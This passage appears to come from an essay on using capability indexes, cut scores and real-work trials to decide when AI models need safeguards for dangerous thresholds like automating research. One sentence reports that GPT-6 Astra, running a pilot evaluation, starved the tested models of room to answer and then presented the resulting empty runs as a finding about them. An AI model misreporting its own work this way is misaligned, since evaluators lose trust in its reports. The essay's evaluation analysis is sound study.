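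How much risk to accept is a separate decision. Suppose leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be ten times as bad as adding them to a safe one. The developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a standard error of 4 and no prior information about the model, the chance reaches that level at a score of about 60, five points below the cut, so a model that scored 62 should get the safeguards.

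A cut score also needs a stable scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed them at 169 and 166, probably because Epoch had added results and refitted the index. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been below a cut score of 168 at first and above it later, although its abilities had not changed. A developer could prevent this by fixing the set of benchmarks, but models would then reach the benchmarks' ceiling sooner.

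### Averages and missing skills

An average lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Suppose automating research takes four skills, and two agents have these chances of success at each:

| | Ideas | Coding | Running experiments | Checking results | Average | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 95% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 76% | 17% |
| Agent Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% |

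Agent X has the higher average, but Agent Y completes nearly twice as many projects if each project needs all four steps to succeed and the steps succeed or fail independently. A rule that requires at least 60% on every skill would pass Y and fail X. Testing specialists call this kind of rule "conjunctive" and a rule based on the average "compensatory".

Current indexes can hide such differences. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks alone. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and law. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering, a skill that most AI research depends on.

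Requiring a pass on every part suits medical licensing, where passing an unqualified doctor is the more dangerous mistake, but in AI safety it is more dangerous to miss a model that is over the threshold. If a capable model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten required parts, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time, and the developer will wrongly call it safe 65% of the time. Each part therefore needs a low passing mark and several attempts.

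The right rule also depends on which threshold the developer is testing. Replacing a whole research staff requires every necessary skill, so a clear and persistent lack of one is good evidence that a model can't do it. Accelerating research doesn't require every skill, because an agent that only codes and runs experiments could still speed up the work greatly if people supply the ideas and check the results. Anthropic thought such narrow abilities were unlikely to dramatically accelerate its progress, but it did not rule this out.

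### Does the index predict real work?

Index scores would support a threshold decision better if they predicted how well models do real jobs. Researchers at Epoch AI tested this with their own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, one attempt per task and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

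The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

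Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly equal scores at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the graded work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

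The 17-point gap means that an evaluator could not have relied on the index to choose between these two models for Epoch's work. Some of the gap may be luck. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be larger than chance usually produces, but still a very imprecise estimate. Comparing two models also can't show how well an index predicts work in general. In October, Epoch's index correctly placed Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra among the strongest models. Ranking the strongest models against each other is harder, as Hardy and colleagues found on another leaderboard, and developers make most of their threshold decisions about those models.

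Epoch's staff write reports and build charts but do not train frontier models, so their results don't directly measure a model's ability to automate AI research. A developer could run the same kind of test on its own projects. People should do the grading, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

The grading rule matters as much as the choice of projects. The Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance jobs, gives no partial credit and counts a project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released. The share of whole projects completed is closer to what a replacement threshold describes than the share of requirements met,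 because an employer who receives 65% of a job must pay someone to finish it before using it.

### What each kind of scale can support

| Kind of evidence | Decision it can support | What a bigger decision would need |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure on a necessary task | Ruling out an ability that requires the task | Harder tasks, once models pass |
| Average of normalized scores | Choosing which models to examine more closely | A tested link between scores and real research |
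| Time equivalents | Choosing which similar jobs to try giving to an AI | More timed human attempts, especially at long tasks |
| Index of latent ability | Noticing that progress may have changed pace | A justified spacing of the scale and evidence about the cause |
| Whole projects graded by people | Judging whether a model can replace people at that kind of work | Projects from every part of the research |

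An index is most useful here as an early warning. A false alarm leads only to further investigation, so the developer can set the cut score well below the level that would worry it and tolerate a large standard error. If a model reaches the cut score, the developer can test the necessary skills one at a time, give the model whole research projects, and measure how much faster teams work with it. The developer needs to justify its final decision with that evidence and let outside reviewers see enough of it to challenge the decision.
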